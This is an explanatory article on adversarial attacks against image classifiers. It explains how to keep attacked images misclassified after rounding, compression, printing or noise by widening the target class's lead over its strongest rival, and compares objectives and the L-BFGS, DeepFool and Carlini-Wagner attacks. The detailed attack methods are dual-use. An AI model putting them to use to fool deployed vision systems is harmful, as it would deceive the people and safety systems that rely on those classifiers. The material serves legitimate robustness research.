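# Making adversarial examples tolerate noise by widening the gap between the target class and its strongest rival

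## Adversarial examples and why noise can undo them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. In most of this research, the inputs are photographs and the classifier is a neural network. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013.

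Faint changes are also easy to undo. An image may be rounded, compressed, resized or photographed before it reaches the classifier, and any of these steps can restore the correct label. One way around this is to keep altering the image after the label flips, until the attacker's target class leads every other class by a wide margin. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proposed this to maximise an example's "noise tolerance".

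### From pixels to a label

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour. Even a small 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

The network passes the list through its layers and ends with one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities. If the logits are $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the probability of class $i$ is

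$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

Each $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the $p_i$ sum to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label is also the class with the highest logit.

A made-up network has three classes: cat, dog and ship. The table tracks one photograph of a cat through an attack and then a small disturbance, such as saving the file again at lower quality.

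| Image | Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Probabilities (cat, dog, ship) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | cat |
| After the attack | 1.4, 1.5, 0.0 | 0.43, 0.47, 0.10 | dog |
| After the attack and the disturbance | 1.5, 1.4, 0.0 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.10 | cat |

The attack worked, but the logit for dog was only 0.1 higher than the logit for cat. A disturbance that moved two logits by 0.1 each reversed the result. If the attacker had continued until the logits were 3.0 for dog and 0.5 for cat, the same disturbance would not have changed the predicted class.

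### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class, called the target class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a targeted attack that makes a system label every face as George Clooney. Untargeted attacks are easier, but the mistakes they produce can be trivial, such as when a network that classifies many dog breeds mistakes a Siberian husky for an Alaskan malamute. Noise can also undo a targeted attack without undoing an untargeted one. If it changes the cat picture's label from "dog" to "ship", an attacker who wanted "dog" has failed, but one who wanted any wrong label has still succeeded.

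Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects each logit. The US standards agency NIST (2025) includes the training data in its definition and gives the main reason for studying white-box attacks, which is that they test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the network's internals and may only be able to submit images and see the answers. White-box access is a smaller advantage than it seems, because a black-box attacker can train a substitute network on those answers, attack the substitute, and often fool the original with the same image.

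The perturbation is the difference, pixel by pixel, between the altered image and the original, and its measured size is the distortion. Three norms, or ways of boiling a list of changes down to one number, are in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values change.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
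- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

Suppose an image has four pixels on the 0-to-1 scale. Raising one by 0.3 and lowering another by 0.4 gives an L0 of 2, an L2 of 0.5 and an L-infinity of 0.4. Raising all four by 0.25 gives the same L2, but L0 doubles to 4 and L-infinity falls to 0.25. Whether a change is "small" therefore depends on the norm, and Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three matches human vision exactly. An L-infinity limit of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale is about 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale.

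### The decision boundary and the way to the classifier

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's top two classes tie. In the table above, the attacked photograph has just crossed the boundary between cat and dog. The network's arithmetic determines where the boundary lies, which need not be where a person would be unsure of the class. Many of the boundary images reproduced in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) clearly belong to one class to a human viewer.

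An attacker who wants the least possible distortion will tend to stop just past the boundary, where small later changes to the image can undo the attack. Rounding is often the first such change, because attacks typically compute with real numbers while ordinary image files store whole ones. If the attack raises a pixel from 120 to 120.4, rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 120. If the attack raises it to 120.6, the file stores 121, a larger change than the attacker planned. Truncation, which drops the decimals, removes both changes. *DMS* (2024) links this loss of precision to changes in how often attacks succeed. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, object that most papers leave out the rounding step, although a deceptive image has to be stored in bytes to be published. They add that recent attacks had made distortions so small that rounding altered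 them considerably. Carlini and Wagner had already found images that the Inception v3 network mislabelled after a change to only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. That is a change of one level on the 0-to-255 scale, and rounding alone can shift a value by half a level.

Compression can also undo an adversarial perturbation. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, point out that hosting services often resize and compress shared images with settings the services choose. JPEG, the most common photographic format, saves space by discarding fine detail, so it can remove a faint perturbation. In an example from *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), a model labels a perturbed stop sign as a speed-limit sign for 100, and JPEG compression restores the correct label. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested JPEG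 compression on perturbations of different sizes from a quick one-step attack. Compression often, though not always, recovered much of the accuracy lost to small perturbations, but it was not enough on its own against larger ones.

Compression does not protect a classifier in general. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) let the attacker perturb the compressed form of the image, and the attacks were substantially more effective than pixel attacks with the same nominal limit on perturbation size. They argue that compression discards information and so shrinks the margins between classes. Much of the difference from the earlier results is probably because compression there came after the attack and damaged the perturbation, whereas here the attacker works with the compressed image from the start.

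### Counting what survives

Noise tolerance is the amount of random disturbance an adversarial example can take and still keep its target label. Researchers measure it over a set of images by applying a disturbance and calculating the survival rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples that keep the target label. Luo and colleagues call this rate robustness and count only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

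*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced an older, opposite measure called the destruction rate. Among images that the network labels correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, it is the share that a transformation returns to the correct label.

Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly. An attack changes the label of 80 of those 90 to the target class and leaves the other 10 correctly labelled. After compression, 50 of the 80 still have the target label, 20 have returned to the correct label, and 10 have moved to some third class. The survival rate is 50/80, or 62.5%, and the destruction rate is 20/80, or 25%. The two rates do not add up to 100% because the 10 images in a third class count towards neither.

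There can be many of these stray images. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) reports that adding random noise to an adversarial example does not generally recover the true class, which becomes more probable but not the most probable. A targeted attack can therefore mostly fail and still have a low destruction rate, so the survival rate is the fairer measure for targeted attacks. Panebianco et al. instead measure the share of examples whose confidence falls below a set threshold after compression. Those examples can still have the wrong label, so this share cannot replace either rate.

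Noise tolerance can also be measured for a single image. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, shifting every value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An image is (γ, σ)-stable if at least a share γ of all possible noisy copies would keep its label, and the sampled copies give an estimate of that share. The image's persistence is the largest σ up to which it stays stable, with γ fixed, usually at 0.7. For large networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on photographs (ImageNet), adversarial examples had significantly lower persistence than natural images.

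Distance to the decision boundary does not fully explain why noise undoes adversarial examples but rarely affects natural images. *The Odds are Odd* reports that, along the straight line from a natural image to its adversarial version, the natural image is slightly closer to the boundary on average. Yet random noise rarely makes a network mislabel a natural photograph, even when the noise is much larger than an adversarial perturbation. Evidently, the boundary can be close to a natural image in a few directions that random noise almost never takes. Among adversarial examples, however, greater distance does accompany greater tolerance to noise. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), ordinary adversarial examples lay very close to the boundary, while those built to withstand Gaussian noise lay further inside the target class.

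### The printed photographs of 2016

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate in an experiment that tested whether adversarial examples would still work when the classifier saw them through a camera. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker could feed a file directly to the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, without adjusting the attacks to account for the printer or camera. They printed clean and altered versions on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone in ordinary indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance. Software then cropped each picture out of the photograph, using QR codes in the corners of the sheet.

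Many of the examples were still misclassified after being photographed. For a one-step attack that could change each value by up to 16 levels out of 255, the network labelled 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images correctly, against 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. Photography alone lowered accuracy somewhat, but the attack caused most of the errors. The destruction rate for this attack was 12.5%. At the same size limit, it was 40.4% for a many-step attack and 72.2% for a many-step attack aimed at the class the network considered least likely. The many-step attacks made finer perturbations, which the authors thought printing and photographing were more likely to destroy.

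To measure each effect separately, Kurakin and colleagues also applied one transformation at a time to 1,000 images on a computer. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the examples from the one-step and the untargeted many-step attack, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of the examples from the many-step attacks, but none of them undid every example.

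They repeated the photo experiment on images picked to favour the attacker. The network had to label the clean version correctly and the altered version wrongly, with a probability of at least 0.8 for its top class. The table gives the destruction rates at the largest and smallest size limits they tried.

| Attack | Size limit (levels of 255) | Randomly chosen images | Confidently mislabelled images |
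|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| One-step | 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Many-step | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Many-step | 2 | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Many-step, least likely class | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Many-step, least likely class | 2 | 82.1% | 93.1% |

If the top class has a probability of at least 0.8, no other class can have more than 0.2, so every example in the right-hand column began with a lead of at least 0.6. At all four size limits, these examples survived more often than those in the left-hand column for the one-step attack, but less often for both many-step attacks. The authors suspected that many-step attacks reach high confidence through subtle adjustments between pixels, which a photograph does not preserve. Each experiment used only 102 images, and the two columns cover different ones, so the individual differences are rough. Printing and photographing also differ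 from adding random noise, because they shift, blur and recolour an image all at once. Even so, a wide lead on the attacker's own computer did not guarantee that the label would survive printing and photographing.

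## Two ways to measure the gap: probabilities and logits

The confidently mislabelled photographs in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment began with a lead of at least 0.6 in probability. Researchers also measure leads in logits. The two measures can rank the same two adversarial examples differently. An attack that tries to widen the lead in one measure can also stall where it would have continued using the other.

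### The definitions and how to convert between them

Let $t$ be the target class. The probability gap, which Luo and colleagues maximise, is the target's probability minus the largest probability of any other class:

$$\text{gap} = P_t - \max_{i \neq t} P_i$$

The logit margin $m$ is the same difference taken before softmax:

$$m = z_t - \max_{i \neq t} z_i$$

Softmax preserves order, so the same class $r$ is the strongest rival in both formulas. Both quantities are positive when the classifier gives the target label, zero when the target ties with its strongest rival, and negative otherwise.

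Softmax also divides $e^{z_t}$ and $e^{z_r}$ by the same sum. The sum cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves $P_t / P_r = e^{z_t - z_r}$, and therefore

$$m = \ln \frac{P_t}{P_r}$$

Anyone who has only the probabilities can therefore still calculate the logit margin. In the made-up network of the previous section, the cat photograph had a logit margin of 0.1 and a probability gap of about 0.04 when the network first classified it as "dog". With logits of 3.0 for dog and 0.5 for cat, the margin would be 2.5 and the gap about 0.81.

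Converting a margin into a gap also requires knowing how much probability the remaining classes hold. With only two classes they hold none, and

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = \tanh\frac{m}{2}$$

With more than two classes, the gap is $(P_t + P_r)\tanh(m/2)$, which is at most the two-class value and can be much smaller. If a network has 1,000 classes, a target logit of 2 and a logit of 0 for everything else, the margin is 2 but the gap is only about 0.006. The same margin between two classes gives a gap of 0.76.

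The probability gap and the logit margin can rank examples in opposite orders. Suppose a ten-class network gives one example a probability of 0.6 for the target and 0.3 for the strongest rival, and gives another 0.25 for the target and 0.083 for each of the nine other classes. The first example has the wider probability gap (0.30 against 0.17), but the second has the wider logit margin (1.10 against 0.69).

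If the target class loses probability $a$ and a rival gains $b$, the rival catches up only when $a + b$ reaches the probability gap. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) use this gap to bound how often an adversarial example keeps its target label on unfamiliar classifiers. They assume that the gap is $\gamma$ on an ideal classifier, and that real classifiers differ from the ideal one by at most $D$ on average in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The target label then holds on at least a share $1 - 2D/\gamma^2$ of the real classifiers. With $D = 0.05$, a gap of 0.5 guarantees 60% and a gap of 0.9 guarantees 88%, while a gap below about 0.32 guarantees nothing. The bound gives a reason to expect wide gaps to help, but it cannot certify any particular image because nobody can observe the ideal classifier.

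### When the target's own probability is not enough

Luo and colleagues argue that an attack should take into account the strongest rival's probability as well as the target's. They illustrate this with two altered versions of one picture, both labelled "ship" with probability 0.6. After JPEG compression at quality 60, the version with the wider gap was still classified as a ship, with probability 0.5. The other was classified as a dog, with probability 0.52, and its probability for ship fell to 0.36. One pair of images shows only that this can happen, but the arithmetic supports the point. In the table's rows for 0.99 and 0.9999, the strongest rival has all the remaining probability, which is the worst case for the attacker.

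| Target probability | Strongest rival | Probability gap | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.60 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 9.21 |

While the target's probability is below one half, raising it can favour a failed attack over a successful one. With three classes, for example, an attack fails if the target has probability 0.40 and its rivals have 0.45 and 0.15, but succeeds if the target has 0.35 and its rivals have 0.33 and 0.32.

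Untargeted attacks have a similar problem when they only try to lower the correct class's probability. The usual objective is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of one class's probability. An untargeted attack raises it for the correct class, and a targeted attack lowers it for the target. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a small classifier on which the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy leaves the label correct, while a perturbation that maximises the margin of a wrong class over the correct one changes the label. This can happen because the probability the correct class loses may be spread over several wrong classes, none of which overtakes it.

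*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) compared cross-entropy with a margin objective in Square Attack, an untargeted black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps the ones that improve its objective. Against ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, the attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin objective. The cross-entropy rate rose to 98.0% when the attack settled on one wrong class partway through and pursued it from then on. Square Attack uses no gradients, so a vanishing gradient cannot explain the difference. The attack apparently did worse with cross-entropy because it failed to pick one rival class and stay with it.

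Luo and colleagues' objection matters much less once the target is nearly certain. At a target probability of 0.99, no rival can have more than 0.01, so the probability gap must lie between 0.98 and 0.99. An attack that reaches this target probability has widened the probability gap whether or not it tracked the rival. The logit margin can still vary, however. With 1,000 classes, it can be anywhere from 4.6, if one rival holds the whole remaining 0.01, to about 11.5, if the other 999 classes share it equally.

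### Saturation

The last two rows of the table show the main weakness of the probability gap. When the target's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the gap grows by less than 0.02, because it can never exceed 1. An attacker who tracked only the gap would see almost no progress. The logit margin has no upper limit, and its lowest possible value doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 over the same change.

An attack that follows the gap has the same difficulty. White-box attacks usually work from a gradient, a list of how much the objective would change for a tiny change to each pixel value. With two classes, the gradient of the gap is the gradient of the logit margin multiplied by the slope of $\tanh(m/2)$, which works out as

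$$\frac{d\,\text{gap}}{dm} = 2P_t(1 - P_t)$$

The slope is 0.5 at the decision boundary, where $m = 0$, and about 0.02 at a target probability of 0.99. At 0.9999 it is 0.0002, so the gradient still points in the same direction but is 2,500 times shorter than at the boundary. The curve is symmetric, so the slope is also 0.0002 when the original class is almost certain and the target's probability is 0.0001.

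A short gradient does not affect many attacks, because they use only the sign of each entry and move every pixel value by a fixed amount. But these attacks still need gradients that computer arithmetic can represent. With two classes and a logit margin of 20, the rival's probability is about 0.000000002, and the target's probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace failures of cross-entropy attacks to this loss of precision. Rounding destroys more of the gradient as the difference between the top two logits grows, and an attack that fails for this reason makes a network look more robust than it is. Their remedy divides all the logits by that difference and multiplies them by a constant before applying softmax. An earlier version set the constant to 1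 by trial, while theirs derives it from an error analysis. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs, they report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy or a plain margin objective. They object that the plain margin, although it avoids the exponentials that cause the loss of precision, ignores all but two of the logits.

### Smoothing the maximum over rivals

Both definitions contain a maximum, which is awkward to optimise. Luo and colleagues say that ordinary gradient descent does not apply because the maximum is not differentiable. Strictly, a maximum lacks a gradient only where two rivals tie. Elsewhere its gradient involves only the current strongest rival, so an attack that pushes that rival down may let another overtake it. Near a tie, the attack can keep switching between the two.

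Their solution replaces the maximum with a smooth function called log-sum-exp:

$$\max(x, y) \approx \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(e^{kx} + e^{ky}\right)$$

The exponentials magnify the difference between the inputs, so the largest one dominates the sum, and the logarithm undoes the magnification. The constant $k$ sets the strength of the magnification. For two rivals with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, $k = 1$ gives $\ln(1.221 + 1.105) \approx 0.84$, which is useless as an estimate of the maximum, 0.2. With $k = 100$, the terms are $e^{20}$ and $e^{10}$, so the second is tiny beside the first and the result is about 0.2000005.

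The approximation is never too low, and it is too high by at most $\ln(n)/k$, where $n$ is the number of values inside the maximum. For two rivals, this limit is 0.69 at $k = 1$ and 0.007 at $k = 100$. The error reaches the limit only if every rival has the same probability. On a 1,000-class network with 999 rivals, the error at $k = 100$ can be as large as 0.07, which is not negligible for a gap that cannot exceed 1. Because the formula overstates the strongest rival, an attacker who relies on the smoothed gap will not overestimate the true one.

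Smoothing also divides the gradient's downward push among the rivals in proportion to $e^{kP_i}$. In the example, the two rivals receive 52% and 48% at $k = 1$, while at $k = 100$ the stronger one receives practically all of it. A large $k$ therefore approximates the maximum more closely but switches between rivals almost as abruptly. It can also cause overflow, because $e^{100}$ is too large for a 32-bit number. The usual precaution is to subtract the largest exponent from every exponent before exponentiating and add it back, divided by $k$, at the end.

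Applied to logits with $k = 1$, log-sum-exp turns the logit margin into something familiar. The target's logit minus the smoothed maximum of the others equals $\ln\big(P_t/(1-P_t)\big)$, the logarithm of the odds that the classifier gives the target. Cross-entropy can be written in terms of this quantity alone:

$$-\ln P_t = \ln\left(1 + e^{-s}\right), \qquad s = \ln\frac{P_t}{1 - P_t}$$

Lowering the cross-entropy of the target is therefore the same as raising a smoothed logit margin, with steadily diminishing returns as the margin grows.

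### Seven objectives on handwritten digits

Carlini and Wagner's attack, which the next section describes in full, minimises the distortion plus a constant $c$ times an objective $f$. Each $f$ is meant to be zero or less exactly when the classifier gives the target label. To test how much the choice of $f$ matters, they compared seven candidates on 1,000 MNIST instances, searching for the best $c$ in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps each. They also tried three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. The results below are for change of variables, which rewrites each pixel as a function whose value cannot leave that range. In the average case the target was a randomly chosen wrong class, and in the worst case it was the wrong class that was hardest to reach.

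| Objective | Built from | Success, average case | Mean L2, average case | Success, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| $f_2$ | Probability gap | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| $f_3$ | Probability gap, smoothed at zero | 44% | 3.47 | 17% |
| $f_4$ | Target probability compared with 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| $f_5$ | Logarithm of the target probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
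| $f_6$ | Logit margin | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
| $f_7$ | Logit margin, smoothed at zero | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

The formula printed for $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that cannot be positive, so it presumably contains a misprint.

The probability gap failed more often than it succeeded, while the logit margin never failed. The probability gap's average distortion was lower, 3.22 against 3.47, but the comparison is misleading because the averages cover only successful attacks, and the probability gap succeeded mostly on the easier cases. The other two ways of handling the pixel range raised its average-case success to only 63% and 74%. Carlini and Wagner report the same ordering on CIFAR-10. They also call cross-entropy the worst performer, but that is true only when comparing distortion among the four objectives that always succeeded.

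They attribute this to a form of saturation. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from a natural image to its adversarial version, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. The average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ around the natural image and about $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant $c$ large enough to move the image is then about a million times too large near the boundary, where it outweighs the distortion term and makes the attack greedy. For $f_4$, the best constant averaged $10^6$.

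Carlini and Wagner apply this argument to cross-entropy as well, but it does not seem to fit. With two classes, cross-entropy changes with the logit margin at a rate of $1 - P_t$, which is close to 1 while the target is improbable, so an attack can start easily. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time. The results in the table divide more neatly by whether the objective uses raw probabilities. The three objectives that often failed do, while the four that always succeeded use logits or log probabilities.

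The result is a reason to avoid trading off the probability gap against distortion with a fixed weight. But Luo and colleagues' algorithm uses the gap's gradient only to rank pixels, and shrinking every entry of the gradient by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Cross-entropy, the target's logit and the margin

Cross-entropy flattens only as the target class's probability nears 1, but an attacker who keeps widening the lead after the label has flipped is pushing the probability toward that flat region. Much of the evidence comes from research on transfer, in which an image built on one network, the surrogate, is reused on others. Transfer is a different test from noise, because the classifier changes while the image stays the same, but it does show which objectives keep widening the lead and whether a wider lead helps on other networks.

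Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked the top three logits of 50 targeted adversarial examples during an attack on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the margin rose quickly in the first few steps and then stopped growing at around 10. Further steps lowered the logits together. The cross-entropy gradient pushes away from each rival and towards the target in proportion to that rival's probability, so it vanishes as the rivals' probabilities approach zero. With two classes, the target's probability is already 0.9975 at a margin of 6.

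One way around this, proposed by Zhao, Liu and Larson in 2021, is to drop softmax and maximise the target's logit. The gradient with respect to that logit is then constant, however confident the network becomes. Weng and colleagues found that the margin kept growing throughout. However, the objective doesn't include the rivals' logits, which also rose considerably over many steps.

Weng and colleagues instead kept cross-entropy and divided every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before softmax. If cross-entropy normally stalls at a margin of 10, then with $T = 5$ it stalls at 50. As $T$ becomes very large, the probabilities even out across the classes, and the gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of the target-logit objective. Their attack uses sign-based updates, which ignore the gradient's size, so the two objectives become almost interchangeable. At $T = 100$, the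 transfer rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 72.3%, compared with 71.8% for the target logit.

Their other method divides the logits by the current difference between the top two, a step that Yu and colleagues later analysed for its numerical benefits. The top two logits then always differ by exactly 1, so the target's probability can never exceed about 0.73, and the gradient does not vanish.

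*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) independently compared three of these objectives as baselines for its own method. Both studies limited each change to 16 levels out of 255 and used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. Weng and colleagues ran 300 steps, and Zeng and colleagues ran 200. The table gives the percentage of images that a network other than the surrogate classified as the target class.

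| Study, surrogate and tested networks | Cross-entropy | Target logit | Margin scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 42.7 | 71.8 | 76.5 |
| Weng and colleagues, VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.3 | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues, ResNet-50, mean of four networks | 21.1 | 38.6 | 39.9 |
| Zeng and colleagues, VGG-16, mean of four networks | 0.2 | 7.7 | 6.8 |

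Replacing plain cross-entropy made a large difference in both studies, but the choice between the target's logit and margin scaling made very little, except for distant targets. When Weng and colleagues targeted the class that the network ranked last out of 1,000, attacks transferred 7.0% of the time with plain cross-entropy, 23.0% with margin scaling, 52.4% with the target's logit, and 62.5% with cross-entropy at $T = 10$.

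No single temperature works best for every network. On VGG-16, $T = 5$ reached only 7.8%, compared with 13.9% for the target's logit in the same test. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, attribute such differences to how widely each network spreads its logits. They propose a divisor that also takes the standard deviation of the logits into account. Their "logit margin" is the top logit minus the average of all the logits, so it is not comparable with the margin over the strongest rival.

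The most recent comparison is a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They built targeted examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on 13 models (eight ordinary networks and five defences). The target-logit objective averaged 14.8% and Weng and colleagues' margin method 14.5%, or about 11.2% and 11.0% when ResNet-50 itself is excluded. The two were nearly equal, as in the earlier studies. The benchmark does not include plain cross-entropy among these objectives, so it cannot confirm the large improvement those studies found.

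Clean feature mixup, which blends features from other, unaltered images into the network's intermediate layers during the attack, averaged 37.7% in the same comparison. Wang and colleagues conclude that manipulating intermediate features consistently beats manipulating the final logits. Their averages support this only for feature mixup, since the other two methods they cite scored 13.3% and 11.6%, below both logit objectives. Still, feature mixup's lead over the logit objectives is many times larger than the difference between those two objectives. For transfer at least, once an objective no longer saturates, refining how it measures the margin gains less than changing what the attack does inside the network.

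## Minimum-distance attacks and where they stop

The logit margin and the other objectives give an attack a direction in which to move an image, but not a distance. Some attacks move the image as deep into the target class as they can within a fixed distance limit. Others search for the shortest move that produces the target label, which leaves the image at the edge of the target class.

### The two problems side by side

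Let $x$ be the original image, $\delta$ the perturbation, $t$ the target class and $C$ the function that returns the classifier's label. A minimum-distance attack tries to solve

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to } C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

A fixed-budget attack tries to solve

$$\text{maximise } m(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

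where $m$ is the logit margin and $\varepsilon$ the limit on perturbation size. Many attacks use cross-entropy in place of $m$. The last condition in each problem keeps every pixel value in the valid range.

The first problem is to find the distance to the nearest error. The second is to find how badly the model fails within a perturbation budget, measured by a margin or a loss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives a definition of robustness for each. For the first, it is the average or median distance to the nearest adversarial example. For the second, it is the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over images.

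Suppose, for simplicity, that the target class starts 10 logits behind its strongest rival, and the margin rises by 5 for every unit of distance in the best direction. The nearest adversarial example is then 2 units away and has a margin of 0. An attack with a budget of 3 units reaches a margin of 5, and one with a budget of 1 unit fails with a margin of −5.

Any nearest adversarial example under L2 or L-infinity has zero margin. If its margin were positive, an attacker could move the image slightly back towards the original and keep the target label, because logits change continuously with the pixels. The new image would be closer to the original, so the first could not have been the nearest. An exact solution therefore lies on the decision boundary, and a practical attack stops just past it. The argument fails for L0, which counts changed pixels. Shrinking a change without removing it leaves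 that count the same, so an example that changes the fewest pixels may have a positive margin.

### L-BFGS

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the first of the two problems with the L2 norm. The condition on the label is hard to handle directly, so they moved it into the quantity to be minimised:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r, t) \quad \text{subject to } x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

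Here $r$ is the perturbation, the loss falls as the network gives the target class a higher probability, and $c$ sets the weight on distance. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients, and repeated this for different values of $c$. This would find the exact nearest adversarial example if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation.

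The search over $c$ brings the image back to the boundary. A cheap distance term lets the loss pull the image far into the target class, and a dear one keeps the image where it started. The closest example comes from the largest $c$ that still produces the target label. (The paper asks for the smallest $c$, which seems to be a slip, since $c$ multiplies the distance.)

They tested six small models on MNIST and measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale. The average distortion needed to bring accuracy to 0% ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. The lowest figure was for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which made no errors under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Examples built for this network seldom fooled others. Only 6.6% fooled a network with two layers of 200 units, whose boundary presumably lay in a slightly different place.

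### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed *DeepFool* to measure the robustness of large classifiers efficiently. The method treats the network as linear, so that a flat surface separates each pair of classes and simple geometry gives the distance to it. Real boundaries curve, so the attack steps to the nearest flat surface, recalculates the gradients and repeats until the label changes. It works only as an untargeted attack.

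*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) sets out the calculation. If $f_\ell$ is the network's output for class $\ell$ and $\ell_0$ is the original class, the estimated distance to class $\ell$ is

$$\frac{|f_\ell(x) - f_{\ell_0}(x)|}{\|\nabla f_\ell(x) - \nabla f_{\ell_0}(x)\|_2}$$

DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance and moves exactly that far. The strongest rival is not always the nearest class. Suppose one class trails the original by 4 logits and the gap closes by 2 per unit of distance, while another trails by 6 and its gap closes by 6 per unit. The first class is 2 units away and the second is only 1, so DeepFool moves toward the second.

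Each DeepFool step moves the image toward a point where two classes have equal scores, so the steps can become very short as the image nears that boundary. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists a termination setting among DeepFool's parameters to prevent vanishing updates.

DeepFool stops at the first wrong label it reaches, even if another is closer in a different direction. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, its average L2 distance was 2.11 on MNIST, compared with 1.36 for their own attack with the easiest target class. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.85 and 0.17.

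### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner also add a distance term to an objective, but put the constant on the objective instead of on the distance. Their L2 attack solves

$$\text{minimise } \left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

over a new variable $w$, which has one entry for each pixel value. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the expression in brackets always gives a valid pixel value. A $w$ of 1.10 gives a pixel of 0.90, and a $w$ of 1.47 gives 0.95. Clipping values to the valid range inside the objective has a drawback that this substitution avoids. Once a pixel has gone past the limit, its gradient is zero and the optimiser cannot tell that bringing it back might help.

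In its basic form, $f$ is the amount by which the strongest rival's logit exceeds the target's, or zero if the target's is larger. Minimizing $f$ moves the image towards the target class until it reaches the boundary, where $f$ has a kink. Past the boundary $f$ is flat, so only the distance term acts, and it pulls the image back towards the original.

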